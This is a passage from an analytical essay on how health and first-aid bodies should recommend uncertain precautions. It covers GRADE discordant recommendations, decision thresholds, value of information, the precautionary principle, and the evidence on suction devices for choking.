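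The new policy gives instructors something to teach, but it risks presenting uncertain judgements as plain instructions. Good practice statements are for cases where the benefit is clear, and task forces wrote "insufficient evidence" because it was not. Only some of the old gaps will qualify if a task force applies ILCOR's criteria strictly. If it applies them loosely, readers will get an instruction with no rating, whereas a weak recommendation with very low certainty would at least show them the doubt.

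### Strong advice on weak evidence

GRADE panels can also make strong recommendations when their certainty is low or very low. These are called discordant recommendations, and GRADE guidance warns panels to make them sparingly, because a strong recommendation leads people to act without further thought even though the true effect may be quite different from the panel's estimate. The Task Force's grid rules out such recommendations, because low certainty can never lead to a letter grade.

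The GRADE working group accepts five exceptions. A table supplied by Guyatt lists them in *When to make strong recommendations based upon low or very low confidence*, a help page for MAGICapp, which is software that panels use to write guidelines.

| Situation | Certainty about benefits | Certainty about harms | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A treatment may save lives in a life-threatening situation | Low or very low | Any level | Give the antiviral drug oseltamivir for avian influenza |
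| The benefit is uncertain but a substantial harm is established | Low or very low | High or moderate | Do not give azathioprine with prednisone for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs |
| Two options seem equally good, and one is clearly safer or cheaper | Low or very low | High or moderate | Treat an early lymphoma linked to the bacterium *H. pylori* by eradicating the bacterium, not with radiotherapy |
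| Two options are known to be equally good, and one may be more harmful | High or moderate | Low or very low | Avoid certain newer oral anticoagulants in pregnancy, because they may harm the unborn child |
| A treatment may cause a catastrophe | Any level | Low or very low | Do not give testosterone to men with prostate cancer, because it may help the cancer to spread |

Most of these exceptions support avoiding something or choosing the safer of two options. Only the exception for life-threatening situations lets a panel strongly recommend adding an unproven measure where people would otherwise do nothing. That exception requires that the side effects are not prohibitive and that the extra cost is small relative to the benefits.

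Although choking is life-threatening, this exception cannot justify telling bystanders to use the device instead of back blows. In the influenza case, WHO had no effective alternative to oseltamivir, but a choking person can be given back blows. The exception comes closer to applying when back blows and abdominal thrusts have already failed, though the first-aid body would still need reason to believe that the device does no serious harm.

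### Would the panel regret it?

MAGICapp explains the exceptions by saying the panel would have "a low level of regret" if later evidence proved its recommendation wrong. This reasoning fits oseltamivir. If the drug did not work against avian influenza, patients would have endured tolerable side effects for no benefit, whereas patients would have died if it did work and WHO had not recommended it.

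The argument depends on knowing the harms, but the exception for life-threatening situations is too loose because it requires tolerable side effects while accepting any level of certainty about them. WHO could draw on experience of oseltamivir in seasonal influenza, but a panel advising on a new treatment may have nothing comparable. Doctors once gave stem cell transplants to women with breast cancer, and the transplants turned out to be highly toxic and of no benefit. The disease was life-threatening and the treatment might have saved the women, so a hopeful panel could have believed that the exception applied. It would be safer to require at least moderate certainty that the harms are tolerable.

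The exceptions can also conflict. A guideline panel recommended against azathioprine with prednisone for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis because the harm was well established, even though the disease is usually fatal and an uncertain treatment for it might seem to qualify as potentially lifesaving. If nobody had yet measured the harm, the same reasoning about regret could have supported a strong recommendation in favour.

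A measure can also do harm by displacing a better one. WHO strongly recommended massaging the uterus to treat heavy bleeding after childbirth, although the evidence was of very low certainty. A member of a WHO panel defended the strong recommendation, saying that massage costs nothing and causes little discomfort. Alexander and his fellow reviewers replied that massage might delay more effective treatment, and judged that the recommendation should have been weak.

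A panel can also regret a mistake only if somebody discovers it. Once a panel strongly recommends a measure, doctors become reluctant to withhold it from a comparison group, so trials become harder to run. The panel may then feel no regret simply because nobody has tested its advice. It is also unlikely to hear about missed benefits, such as the quality of life that men with prostate cancer probably lose by going without testosterone. Panels would do better to ask what patients would lose if the advice were wrong, and whether anyone would find out.

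### How often panels ignore the warning

Discordant recommendations are fairly common. *World Health Organization recommendations are often strong based on low confidence* (2014) counted them in WHO guidelines from 2007 to 2012. Brito, Domecq and colleagues (*The Endocrine Society Guidelines*, 2013) examined the guidelines of a medical society that specialises in hormones, and Chong, Sharp and colleagues (*Strong recommendations from low certainty evidence*, 2023) examined Irish national guidelines.

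| Body | Graded recommendations | Strong | Discordant | Discordant, as share of strong | Discordant, as share of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WHO | 456 | 289 | 160 | 55% | 35% |
| Endocrine Society | 357 | 206 | 121 | 59% | 34% |
| Irish national guidelines | 202 | 151 | 96 | 64% | 48% |

The Irish total includes 18 strong recommendations for which the guideline groups had no studies. Rates vary between organisations. Chong and colleagues cite 12% of strong recommendations for UpToDate, an electronic medical textbook that uses GRADE, and 47% for the Infectious Diseases Society of America.

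These counts overstate the problem, because some discordant recommendations are justified and others are only mislabelled. Alexander's team found that 25 of WHO's 160 discordant recommendations fitted one of the five exceptions, most often the one for catastrophic harm. Another 29 were good practice statements. In 33 cases the panel had rated the evidence too low, and a rating of moderate or high certainty would have justified the strong wording. The remaining 73 (46%) should have been weak recommendations. They made up 16% of all the recommendations WHO issued under GRADE in those years.

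Of the 121 in the Endocrine Society's guidelines, 35 fitted an exception, 43 were good practice statements, 5 rested on evidence that had been rated too low, and 5 were recommendations for research. The other 33, or 9% of all the Society's recommendations, should have been weak recommendations. *Enhancing the Trustworthiness of the Endocrine Society's Clinical Practice Guidelines* describes how the Society has since brought its methods closer to GRADE.

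The Irish results look better, since Chong and colleagues matched over 70% of the discordant recommendations that had some evidence to an exception. They give the number as both 55 and 57 out of 78. Most of the matches were to the exception for life-threatening situations, and half of the guidelines dealt with emergencies. But none of the guidelines had named an exception. The researchers supplied the justifications afterwards, so the matches don't show that the panels relied on them.

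Sorting recommendations in this way takes judgement. Alexander's reviewers agreed reasonably well on whether a WHO recommendation was consistent with GRADE guidance (kappa 0.68, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). They worked from the published documents, and in 89 of the 160 cases they could not easily identify what the panel was comparing its recommended measure with.

### Why WHO panels did it

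Alexander's team also interviewed 13 people, 11 of them panel chairs, who had worked on WHO guidelines containing discordant recommendations (*A number of factors explain why WHO guideline developers make strong recommendations*, 2016).

Many panel members saw little use in weak recommendations. One told the interviewers that "a conditional recommendation isn't worth the paper it is written on". Another thought the label meant nothing in international guidance, because every recommendation depends on local money and staff. Several feared that governments would ignore weak recommendations. Ministries have to choose between many programmes, and one member predicted that "they will just throw out the weak ones". Others worried that patients in poor countries would lose access to a treatment if WHO seemed to hesitate over it.

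Some members also described pressure to meet the needs of health ministries. Others did not want to give a treatment only conditional support when doctors had used it for fifteen or twenty years and there was no evidence that it failed. Some thought a cheap measure with little apparent harm deserved strong support however weak the evidence.

Other members were more confident in the evidence than their own ratings implied. One panel strongly recommended isoniazid, a drug that prevents tuberculosis, for children with HIV who had been exposed to tuberculosis at home. It rated the certainty of the evidence as very low because there were no directly applicable trials in children. Alexander's team thought that trials in adults justified moderate certainty, and the panel member agreed. The panel could have kept its strong recommendation and corrected the rating.

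One member argued that strong advice is right when the logic is compelling, there is an ethical case for acting, and good trials are unlikely in the near future. This is the most serious of the reasons, because some questions will never have direct evidence. But the lack of a future trial does not strengthen the present evidence. It is a reason to search harder for indirect evidence and rate it properly.

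The interviews with panel members have limits. The team could contact only 22 of the 36 people it wanted, and none of the 13 who took part had been a panel's methods chair. Most of the researchers were invested in GRADE to some degree, though they brought in an outside researcher to help analyse the panel members' answers. In separate interviews, five GRADE specialists who had served on WHO panels also blamed members' financial and non-financial conflicts of interest.

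### Does strong wording do more good than harm?

In *Can we trust strong recommendations based on low quality evidence?*, Yao, Guyatt and Djulbegovic (2021) argue that such recommendations often cause harm. They cite the breast cancer transplants and the campaigns that persuaded women to take hormone replacement therapy to prevent heart disease. In their view, the people running such campaigns should have told patients how uncertain the evidence was instead of putting unjustified faith in a treatment. They add that strong recommendations discourage the randomised trials that could correct them.

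Yao and colleagues are particularly critical of organisations that publish separate "consensus based" guidelines when the evidence is poor. They examined guidelines from the main American heart and cancer societies. The odds of an inappropriate discordant recommendation were 2.6 times as high in the heart societies' consensus guidelines as in their evidence-based ones, and 5.1 times as high in the cancer society's. Consensus guidelines are meant for subjects with weaker evidence, so the subjects may explain some of this gap. Still, Yao and colleagues make a good case that calling a guideline a consensus should not exempt a panel from the usual rules.

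Alexander is concerned that a strong recommendation from WHO may lead governments to set aside well-founded doubts about whether a measure suits their country. A country with little money has to rank many possible programmes, and its officials take a strong recommendation to mean that they need not consider the matter further.

Panel members make most of the opposing case, but Alexander takes it seriously. He accepts that GRADE may undervalue observational studies, so some discordant recommendations may rest on better evidence than their ratings imply. He also concedes that an overly strong recommendation might be better than one that nobody follows. If a treatment probably saves lives and ministries fund only what WHO strongly recommends, cautious wording could lead to preventable deaths.

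This argument depends on whether people ignore weak recommendations. An early study of uptake, which Alexander cites, found that strong recommendations were adopted more often, but that a very substantial number of conditional ones were adopted too. The panel members were therefore right that strong wording has more influence, but they were wrong to suggest that weak wording has almost none. One study cannot show how ministries would treat a particular measure, and the gap in uptake may matter most where budgets are smallest.

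Strong wording also has a drawback that is easy to miss when a panel considers one measure at a time. Ministries respond to strong recommendations because they expect good evidence behind them. If a panel calls a recommendation strong to win money for an uncertain measure, that money may come from a programme with better evidence. If many panels do this, officials can no longer use the word "strong" to tell well-supported measures from uncertain ones. Nearly two-thirds of WHO's graded recommendations were already strong.

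One panel member proposed keeping the strong wording while stating the quality of the evidence. GRADE guidelines already state the quality of the evidence alongside each recommendation, so this helps only if readers look at that rating as well as the wording. A body can do more by making its weak recommendations specific enough to follow. If the first-aid body thought the device probably does more good than harm as a last resort, it could write: "We suggest using the device only after back blows and abdominal thrusts have failed (weak recommendation, very low certainty)." An instructor could teach that sentence, and a school with little money would still know it could reasonably decline to buy the device.

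## When is it better to advise now than to wait for a test?

How sure a body must be that a precaution works before recommending it, even weakly, depends on what people gain if it works and lose if it does not. A precaution that takes little money or effort and might prevent a terrible harm can be worth recommending even if it will most likely turn out to be useless.

### A threshold for recommending

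Let q be the probability that a precaution works. People gain B if it works and lose H if it does not. H includes injuries, money and the value of anything better that the precaution displaces. The expected gain from recommending it is qB − (1 − q)H, which is positive when

q > H/(B + H)

Suppose a precaution would avert 100 units of harm a year if it worked and cause 20 units a year if it did not. If the only alternative is never to recommend it, a body should recommend it when its chance of working is above 20/120, or about 17%. A body that gives it a 30% chance should therefore recommend it.

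Doctors use the same formula to decide whether to treat a patient without a firm diagnosis. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, write it as 1/(1 + B/H), following the physicians Pauker and Kassirer. Here the threshold applies to the probability that the patient has the disease, rather than the probability that the treatment works. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives two contrasting examples. Doctors may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly, but they want to be almost certain of the diagnosis before they start chemotherapy for a suspicious lung lesion.

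B and H depend partly on values. Djulbegovic and colleagues add a weight for how much patients mind the harms of treatment compared with those of the disease. If people minded the precaution's harms twice as much as the harm it prevents, H would be 40 and the threshold would rise to 0.29, so a 30% chance of success would barely be enough.

The benefit of a precaution also depends on how common the original harm is. To find the risk above which a preventive treatment is worthwhile, Djulbegovic and colleagues divide the risk of harm from the treatment by the proportion of events it prevents. If a precaution halves a risk but seriously injures one user in 1,000, and the two harms are equally bad, it is worthwhile only for people whose risk without it is above 2 in 1,000. A measure can therefore make sense in a nursing home where residents often choke but not in a school where pupils rarely do.

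### Waiting a year for a test

Now suppose researchers can run a one-year test that shows for certain whether the precaution works. The body is planning for five years and still puts q at 0.3.

Recommending the precaution now and never testing it gives an expected gain of 0.3 × 100 − 0.7 × 20 = 16 a year, or 80 over five years.

If it waits for the test, it gains nothing in the first year. The test then has a 30% chance of a favorable result. If the result is favorable, it recommends the precaution for the remaining four years and averts 400 units of harm. If the result is unfavorable, it never recommends the precaution and loses nothing. The expected gain from waiting is 0.3 × 400 = 120.

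If it recommends the precaution now while researchers test it, it expects to gain 16 in the first year and the same 120 afterwards, for a total of 136, the highest of the three options. This option beats waiting whenever q is above the original threshold of 0.17, because the expected gain in the first year is then positive.

Sometimes, though, a recommendation would prevent the test, so the body must choose between recommending now and waiting. Recommending yields 5 × (100q − 20(1 − q)) = 600q − 100, and waiting yields 400q. Recommending is therefore better only when q is above 0.5, which is three times the threshold that would apply if the test could go ahead anyway.

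More generally, if the body is planning for T years and the test takes t years, recommending without a test beats waiting when

q/(1 − q) > (T/t) × (H/B)

The case for advising now is stronger when the test is slow and weaker when the advice will stay in force for a long time. Waiting for a test that takes t years loses t years of benefit if the precaution works, while advice that stays in force for T years causes T years of harm if it doesn't. In the example, a two-year test would lower the break-even probability from 0.5 to one third, while keeping the advice in force for ten years with a one-year test would raise it to two thirds.

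### Which assumptions drive the result

The example assumes a perfect test. Suppose instead that the test is right 80% of the time, whether or not the precaution works. The body would then recommend some useless precautions and reject some that work. Waiting would yield about 85, only slightly more than the 80 from recommending at once. If the test were right less than about 77% of the time, waiting would be worse.

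It also assumes that people stop using the precaution as soon as the body withdraws its advice. If they continued for two more years, recommending while testing would lose a further 0.7 × 20 × 2 = 28 units and yield 108, less than the 120 from waiting. A body that knows its old leaflets stay on classroom walls for years should allow for this delay.

A promised test may never happen. If the body would wait for it indefinitely, waiting is better than recommending the precaution without a test only if there is at least a two-thirds chance of getting results on time. If the body would instead give up after a year and recommend the precaution for the remaining four, a 29% chance is enough, so a deadline makes waiting much safer.

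Finally, the example counts the first year of waiting as zero, which assumes that nobody uses the precaution until the body recommends it. Families are already buying suction devices, so saying nothing would not prevent any harm they do. This weakens the case for waiting, though a body that waits can still warn buyers that nobody knows whether the devices work.

### What a test is worth

The value of information is how much a body's expected result improves if it can learn something before it decides. If the body could learn immediately whether the precaution works, it would expect to gain 0.3 × 500 = 150, compared with 80 from recommending it on present knowledge. The difference of 70 is the expected value of perfect information. It equals the 70% chance that recommending is a mistake multiplied by the 100 units lost if it is. *How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care* notes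 that this value is the most a health system should spend on research into the decision.

A test that takes a year is worth less. If the body recommends the precaution in the meantime, the test raises the expected gain from 80 to 136, so it is worth 56. The test would be worth most, about 67, if q were at the threshold of 0.17. If q were 0.9 or 0.02, it would be worth only 8, because the result probably wouldn't change the body's decision.

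*Practical metrics for establishing the health benefits of research* gives an example of this. A health programme is expected to save 1,868 years of healthy life, but paying for it would displace other care that would save 1,500, leaving a net gain of 368. Research would change the decision only if it showed the programme to be much less effective than expected. Allowing for how unlikely that is, the research would be expected to save 59 years of healthy life, and would be worth at most $17,800 if it informed only that decision.

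Waiting for research can be worthwhile even when the delay causes a large loss of health. *Putting the substance in substantial evidence* gives an example in which two years of research would reduce, but not remove, the uncertainty about a new treatment. Better decisions for 5,000 later patients would save 435.5 years of good health, and the delay would lose 127.4, leaving a net gain of 308.1 years.

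When a decision-maker can either gather more information or make a final choice, the best policy often has two thresholds. *Population-level intervention and information collection in dynamic healthcare policy* describes a model by McCardle in which a firm adopts a technology if its expected benefit is above the upper threshold, rejects it if the benefit is below the lower one, and gathers more information in between. The best policy for the precaution also has two thresholds if recommending it would prevent the test and the test costs 20 units. The body should then reject the precaution if q is below 0.05, test it if q is between 0.05 and 0.4, and recommend it without a test if q is above 0.4.

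Health economists distinguish two ways of combining a decision with a study, "approval with research" and "only in research", which corresponds to a research-only recommendation. According to *Calculating the Expected Net Benefit of Sampling for Survival Data*, withholding approval may be better when a new technology has high, unrecoverable upfront costs, when adoption would be hard to reverse, or when approval would make it harder to collect data. Delaying approval harms patients who would have benefited from the technology in the meantime.

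### Option value and irreversible harm

When a recommendation would prevent the test, waiting yields 40 units more than recommending. The body gives up an expected gain of 16 units in the first year to avoid an expected 56 units of harm later. Waiting is better only because it lets the body choose after the result is known, an advantage called option value.

In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, Sunstein (2008) compares keeping an option open to buying land with gold that is currently too expensive to mine. The investor may never dig, but will be able to if the cost falls.

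When harm is irreversible, option value can decide whether to wait. Suppose that schools that buy the choking device stop teaching abdominal thrusts and would take years to start again. If the device does not work, recommending it causes all 100 units of harm, even if a test exposes the mistake after one year. The probability that the device works is still 0.3, but recommending while testing now yields 0.3 × 500 − 0.7 × 100 = 80 instead of 136. Waiting, which yields 120, becomes the best choice.

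The harm that a precaution is meant to prevent may be irreversible too. If the precaution works only when people start it this year, waiting yields nothing, while recommending it now and testing it still yields 136. Sunstein calls these approaches "wait and learn" and "act, then learn". He thinks the second may suit climate change, because some greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for centuries and it may be impossible to make up for a late start.

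Sunstein points out that every loss is irreversible in one sense, because time runs in only one direction. If a child chokes to death while an advisory body waits for a test, that loss is permanent, but B already includes it. Option value adds to the calculation only if today's decision removes a choice that the body might want later. Sunstein distinguishes this kind of irreversibility from another, which concerns losses that nothing else can replace, such as the extinction of a species. That second kind casts doubt on measuring B and H in the same units, but it doesn't favour either acting or waiting.

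### When nobody agrees on q

These calculations all assumed that q was 0.3. But a device's maker may put it at 0.8 and a sceptical doctor at 0.05, with no data that would change either one's mind. Decision theorists speak of deep uncertainty, or ambiguity, when there is no credible way to assign probabilities.

A body can first check whether its experts' disagreement affects the advice. Experts whose estimates run from 0.2 to 0.45 can all accept the same advice. Their estimates are all above 0.17, so the body should recommend the precaution now if researchers can still test it. If a recommendation would prevent the test, the body should wait, because the estimates are all below 0.5. It needs a further rule only when the estimates fall on both sides of the relevant threshold.

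*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) sets out two decision rules that need no probabilities. Under maximin, the body chooses the option whose worst possible result is least bad. Under minimax regret, it works out how far each option could fall short of the best choice it could have made knowing the truth, then chooses the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. The table applies both rules to the five-year example, assuming the body knows nothing about q.

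| Policy | Total if the precaution works | Total if it does not | Worst result | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommend now, never test | 500 | −100 | −100 | 100 |
| Wait for the test | 400 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Recommend now while testing | 500 | −20 | −20 | 20 |
| Never recommend or test | 0 | 0 | 0 | 500 |

Maximin rules out recommending now, with or without a test, because either could do harm. It ranks waiting and doing nothing equally because both have a worst result of zero, even though waiting does as well as doing nothing in one case and much better in the other. Under minimax regret, the best option is to recommend now while testing. If that option is unavailable, waiting and recommending without a test are tied, because each has a maximum regret of 100.

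Partial knowledge can break this tie. Suppose the experts agree only that q is between 0.1 and 0.6. At 0.1, recommending without a test is expected to turn out 80 units worse than waiting. At 0.6, waiting is expected to turn out 20 units worse than recommending. Minimax regret therefore favours waiting if a recommendation would prevent the test. If the test could still go ahead, minimax regret still favours recommending while testing, whereas maximin favours waiting.

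Critics have long found maximin too pessimistic. *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo* (2024) examines a choice between a familiar policy with known results and a new one that might be worse. Under maximin, a planner keeps the familiar policy whatever the evidence on how many people would prefer the new one. Under minimax regret, the planner chooses as if the new policy's result were expected to fall in the middle of its possible range. Minimax regret is therefore more responsive to evidence, but also easier to manipulate. A seller who persuades the body that a device could avert 1,000 units of harm instead of 100 greatly increases the apparent regret of holding back, without providing any evidence that the device works.

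Minimax regret may also fail to give a single answer. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) proves that when data leave the better treatment uncertain, several rules can have the same maximum regret but lead to different recommendations from the same results.

A body could also give different advice to different groups. Manski shows that a planner who can divide a population between two treatments should do so under the minimax-regret criterion, because this limits the damage from either mistake. If no test were expected, applying this criterion to the example's figures would mean assigning 100/(100 + 20), or five sixths, of the population to the precaution. The largest possible regret would then be about 17 units a year, compared with 20 if everyone used it and 100 if nobody did. National first-aid advice that applied to only five in six schools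 would be hard to defend to parents at the others. But a body could introduce the device in randomly chosen districts first, which would also create the comparison group that a test needs.

None of these rules can identify the best choice, and Manski claims only that they make a choice reasonable. They also cover only the outcomes that the body has thought to list. Doctors using them to assess the heart-rhythm drugs of the 1980s would probably have left out the most important outcome, which was that the drugs could increase deaths.

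### The precautionary principle

Law and environmental policy have a rule for acting before the evidence is complete, called the precautionary principle. It grew out of German environmental policy in the 1970s, and versions of it appear in at least fourteen international documents, according to *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003).

Under the weak form of the precautionary principle, a lack of certainty is not a sufficient reason to do nothing. The 1992 Rio Declaration applies this to threats of "serious or irreversible damage" and says uncertainty should not delay cost-effective measures against them. This fits the threshold formula, which often supports acting when q is well below 1. Sunstein considers the weak form sensible, almost a truism, and useful against people who demand proof of harm before agreeing to any regulation.

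Stronger forms of the precautionary principle require action. The Wingspread Declaration, which a meeting of environmentalists issued in 1998, says that whoever proposes an activity should bear the burden of proof. The legal scholar Richard Stewart describes a "prohibitory" version, under which regulators ban any activity that might cause substantial harm unless its supporters show that it presents no appreciable risk. He also describes milder versions that require a margin of safety or the best available technology.

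Sunstein objects that the strong form of the precautionary principle forbids every option, including inaction, because precautions carry risks too. Strict testing of new drugs protects patients from dangerous ones but keeps useful ones from people who need them. A ban on nuclear power may lead a country to burn more coal. In 2001 American regulators were considering a stricter limit on arsenic in drinking water, which would have cost over $200 million a year and might have saved anywhere from five to more than a hundred lives a year. The head of the Environmental Protection Agency worried that the expense would close some local water systems and drive people to private wells with even more arsenic. The strong form would rule out both recommending the choking device, because it might delay better first aid, and not recommending it, because children might choke without it.

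Sunstein thinks the principle appears to give guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others. They mind losses more than missed gains, and fear unfamiliar dangers more than familiar ones. A first-aid body could easily make this mistake by worrying about injuries from a new device while accepting the deaths that occur with existing methods.

Sachs replies in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* that the strong precautionary principle neither demands zero risk nor ignores trade-offs. In his view, it makes companies investigate the dangers of their products before anyone is harmed. Shifting the burden of proof to the maker of a device does give the maker a reason to pay for a trial. But it is less useful to a body that has to answer schools before the trial is finished, and it can still keep a useful product from people who need it.

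Other defenders restrict the principle to catastrophes. *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change* (Steigleder, Keyserlingk and Richter, 2024) discusses a version that the philosopher Stephen Gardiner derives from John Rawls's conditions for using maximin. Reliable probabilities must be unavailable, some options must have unacceptable outcomes, and people must care little about gains beyond the minimum that maximin guarantees. The invented precaution fails the last condition because people would care a great deal about averting 500 units of harm. Hopster, writing on climate uncertainty, stresses that the threat must also be a realistic possibility, a limit that defenders of the principle generally accept.

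This restriction answers Sunstein's objection when only one option risks catastrophe. If every option does, as when a new treatment might cause deaths during a lethal epidemic, the principle again forbids them all, and the body has to compare probabilities and losses as best it can.

The other main reply is proportionality. In 2000 the European Commission adopted guidelines under which precautionary measures should be proportionate to the chosen level of protection and take account of the advantages and disadvantages of both acting and not acting. Sunstein finds most of this sensible and suggests matching the response to the strength of the evidence. Weak evidence of harm might justify only more research, somewhat stronger evidence might justify telling the public, and regulation would need stronger evidence still. For the choking device, early reports of injuries could justify a study and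 a warning to buyers well before there was enough evidence to tell schools to remove the devices they own.

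## When should a body advise against an untested precaution?

A guidance body should advise against a precaution when it expects the precaution to leave people worse off, which means the precaution's chance of working is below the threshold for recommending it. A body can reach that view before any study has found an injury, because a precaution can do harm in ways other than direct injury.

### How a precaution can do harm

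Direct injury is the easiest harm to see. *Do We Actually Help Choking Children?* (Bieliński, Huntley and colleagues, 2024) cites a series of 41 people who had complications after abdominal thrusts, a standard measure for choking. Of these, 13 died and another 17 needed surgery. The figures don't give a rate of harm, because nobody knows how many people received abdominal thrusts without injury.

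A precaution can also delay or displace a better measure. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 people have a completely blocked airway. Back blows and thrusts save 800 of them if bystanders start at once, and continuing saves 20 more, for a total of 820. Now add a device that clears the blockage in 30% of people. If bystanders try it first, it saves 300. The other 700 receive back blows and thrusts late, which save only 60% of them, or 420, so the total is 720, which is 100 fewer than without the device. If bystanders use the device only after back blows and thrusts have failed, it saves 60 of the remaining 200 people, and the total is 860, which is 40 more than without it.

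Advice to use the device last therefore helps only if enough people follow it. If a share m of bystanders use the device first, the total is 860 − 140m, which drops below 820 when m exceeds about 29%.

False reassurance does harm by making people less careful in other ways. A school that owns a device may stop sending staff on first-aid courses, and a carer who has just used one may not call an ambulance. In *Phase One of a Global Evaluation of Suction-Based Airway Clearance Devices* (Dunne, Osman and colleagues, 2022), users described 35 people as unresponsive, but only 10 of those cases involved a call to the emergency services. The researchers took this as a sign that the records were unreliable. It could also mean that some users thought the device had dealt with the emergency.

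Finally, even a useless product that injures nobody costs money and training time that could have gone to something better.

### Babies on their fronts

Some of the most harmful precautions have cost nothing. For example, many books on baby care from the 1940s to the 1980s told parents to put infants to sleep on their fronts. *Infant sleeping position and the sudden infant death syndrome* (Gilbert, Salanti and colleagues, 2005) found that this advice rested on untested theory.

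Gilbert and colleagues pooled the studies of sleeping position to see when the danger could have become clear. The studies published by 1970 showed that the odds of sudden infant death were about 2.9 times as high for babies who slept on their fronts as for those who slept on their backs (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 7.47). Books were still recommending the front position in 1988. Gilbert and colleagues estimated that a systematic review in 1970 might have prevented more than 10,000 deaths in the United Kingdom, and at least 50,000 across Europe, the United States and Australasia.

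This estimate assumes that parents in 1970 would have followed new advice as readily as parents did twenty years later. The evidence in 1970 was weak by GRADE standards because it was observational and the confidence interval was wide. But nobody had measured any benefit from sleeping on the front. Weak evidence of a fatal harm should be enough for a body to withdraw a precaution it recommended on theory alone, particularly if the alternative is as easy as placing the baby on its back.

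### Keeping infants away from peanuts

Advice to avoid something can also be an untested precaution, though it can seem safer than advice to do something. In 1998 British government advisers told families with a history of allergy to keep peanuts from their children until the age of three, and the American Academy of Pediatrics gave similar advice in 2000. They reasoned that a baby who was never exposed to peanuts could not become allergic to them.

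A comparison published in 2008 cast doubt on the advice to keep peanuts from young children. Peanut allergy was about ten times as common among Jewish children in Britain as among those in Israel, where babies often eat peanut snacks. That year the American Academy of Pediatrics withdrew its advice because the evidence did not support it, but did not yet tell parents to give babies peanuts.

The LEAP trial (Du Toit, Roberts and colleagues, 2015, *Randomized Trial of Peanut Consumption in Infants at Risk for Peanut Allergy*) tested the advice directly. The investigators enrolled 640 infants aged 4 to 10 months who had severe eczema, an egg allergy or both, excluding those who already reacted strongly to peanut on a skin test. They randomly assigned the infants to avoid peanuts or to eat them regularly until age five.

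| Skin test at the start | Allergic at five after avoiding peanuts | Allergic at five after eating peanuts |
|---|---|---|
| No reaction | 13.7% | 1.9% |
| Mild reaction | 35.3% | 10.6% |
| All children | 17.2% | 3.2% |

Among these high-risk children, avoiding peanuts led to about 140 extra cases of allergy per 1,000. The trial does not show that eating peanuts early is safe for the babies it excluded, or that avoiding peanuts does as much harm to children at ordinary risk.

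A careful review could have exposed the danger of front sleeping decades earlier, because the studies already existed. The bodies that advised avoiding peanuts had little evidence to review, but they could have said in 1998 that they did not know whether avoidance helped, as the American academy in effect did ten years later. Doctors could not have discovered either mistake from individual patients, because a baby who died in the night or a child who developed an allergy looked like the problem the advice was meant to prevent.

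### The first verdicts on choking devices

Suction devices for choking are a current example, and guidance bodies have publicly disagreed about them. Two companies make most of them. LifeVac is a face mask attached to bellows, with a one-way valve. Dechoker has a mask, a plunger and a 7.6 cm tube that goes into the mouth and holds down the tongue.

Resuscitation Council UK took a position early, stating in *RCUK’s position on the use of suction-based airway clearance devices* (2018) that it does "not currently support their use". The council reasons that there is too little evidence that the devices are safe or effective, and that they could delay established treatments. It adds that back blows and thrusts are easy to learn and need no equipment. An earlier version of the statement, quoted in Bhanderi and Palmer Hill's *Evaluation of DeChoker, an Airway Clearance Device (ACD)* (2020), also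 said that only trained healthcare professionals should use new devices, and only as part of a formal evaluation.

The council kept its position when it reviewed the statement in September 2021, July 2022 and May 2024. It relied on ILCOR's reviews, and the 2024 text cites no source later than ILCOR's 2022 evidence update.

In January 2020, ILCOR published *Removal of foreign body airway obstruction (BLS 368)* (Couper, Abu Hassan and colleagues, 2020), which rated the evidence for every choking measure as very low certainty, including measures taught for decades. The table gives the reports it found for four of the measures.

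| Measure | Obstructions relieved | Survivors reported | Injury reports | ILCOR's advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back blows | 75 | 13 | 4 | Suggested first |
| Abdominal thrusts | 417 | 189 | 52 | Suggested if back blows fail |
| Finger sweeps | 36 | 6 | 10 | Suggested against when the rescuer cannot see the object |
| Suction devices | 10 | 10 | None reported | No recommendation |

The task force suggested against blind finger sweeps because they could injure the person and had no clear benefit. It made no recommendation on suction devices because ten cases were too few to justify paying for a new technology, and probably too few to give even preliminary data on harm. It also prioritized consistency with existing recommendations.

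That last consideration favours old measures over new ones, with some justification, since millions of people already know how to give back blows, which need no equipment. But it is a poor reason for a body to avoid testing the old measures. By 1986, American bodies had largely dropped back blows in favour of abdominal thrusts. Henry Heimlich, who promoted the thrusts, had called back blows "death blows". Bieliński and colleagues report that the main study supporting him acknowledged funding from an organisation that later became the Heimlich Institute. The American Red Cross now teaches back blows first, so its earlier advice against them was probably a mistake.

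ILCOR also asked people to register every use of a device prospectively, recording the patient's age and condition, what else the rescuers tried, who used the device and what happened. It accepted that this evidence might first appear as published case series.

### Why 97% is not a success rate

Two such series followed. For the 2022 study, Dunne and colleagues collected every usable report that customers had made to the two manufacturers since 2016, covering 124 uses of LifeVac and 61 of Dechoker. In *A 2-year prospective evaluation of airway clearance devices* (2023), Dunne, Viguers and colleagues recruited users over two years and analysed 186 cases independently of the manufacturers, though the manufacturers helped to find participants. Together the studies cover 371 people. In 361 cases (97%), the device was the last measure used before the choking stopped.

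It would be a mistake to tell schools that the device works 97% of the time. Someone who believes a device saved their child has a strong reason to report it, and someone whose relative died has much less. If people are r times as likely to report a success as a failure, then

reported odds of success = r × true odds of success

The reported odds of success are 361 to 10, or about 36 to 1. If successes are ten times as likely as failures to reach the researchers, the true odds are 3.6 to 1 and the device succeeds 78% of the time. If they are 36 times as likely, it succeeds half the time. Nobody knows this ratio, r, and enrolling more volunteers would not reveal it.

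The second study gives a rough idea of how many uses are missing from the analysis. The manufacturers knew of 866 uses during those two years, and 178 of the 186 analysed cases were successes. If all of the analysed cases came from the 866, the success rate could be anywhere from 21%, if every other use failed, to 99%, if every other use succeeded. Neither extreme is likely, and the range doesn't account for uses that the manufacturers never heard about.

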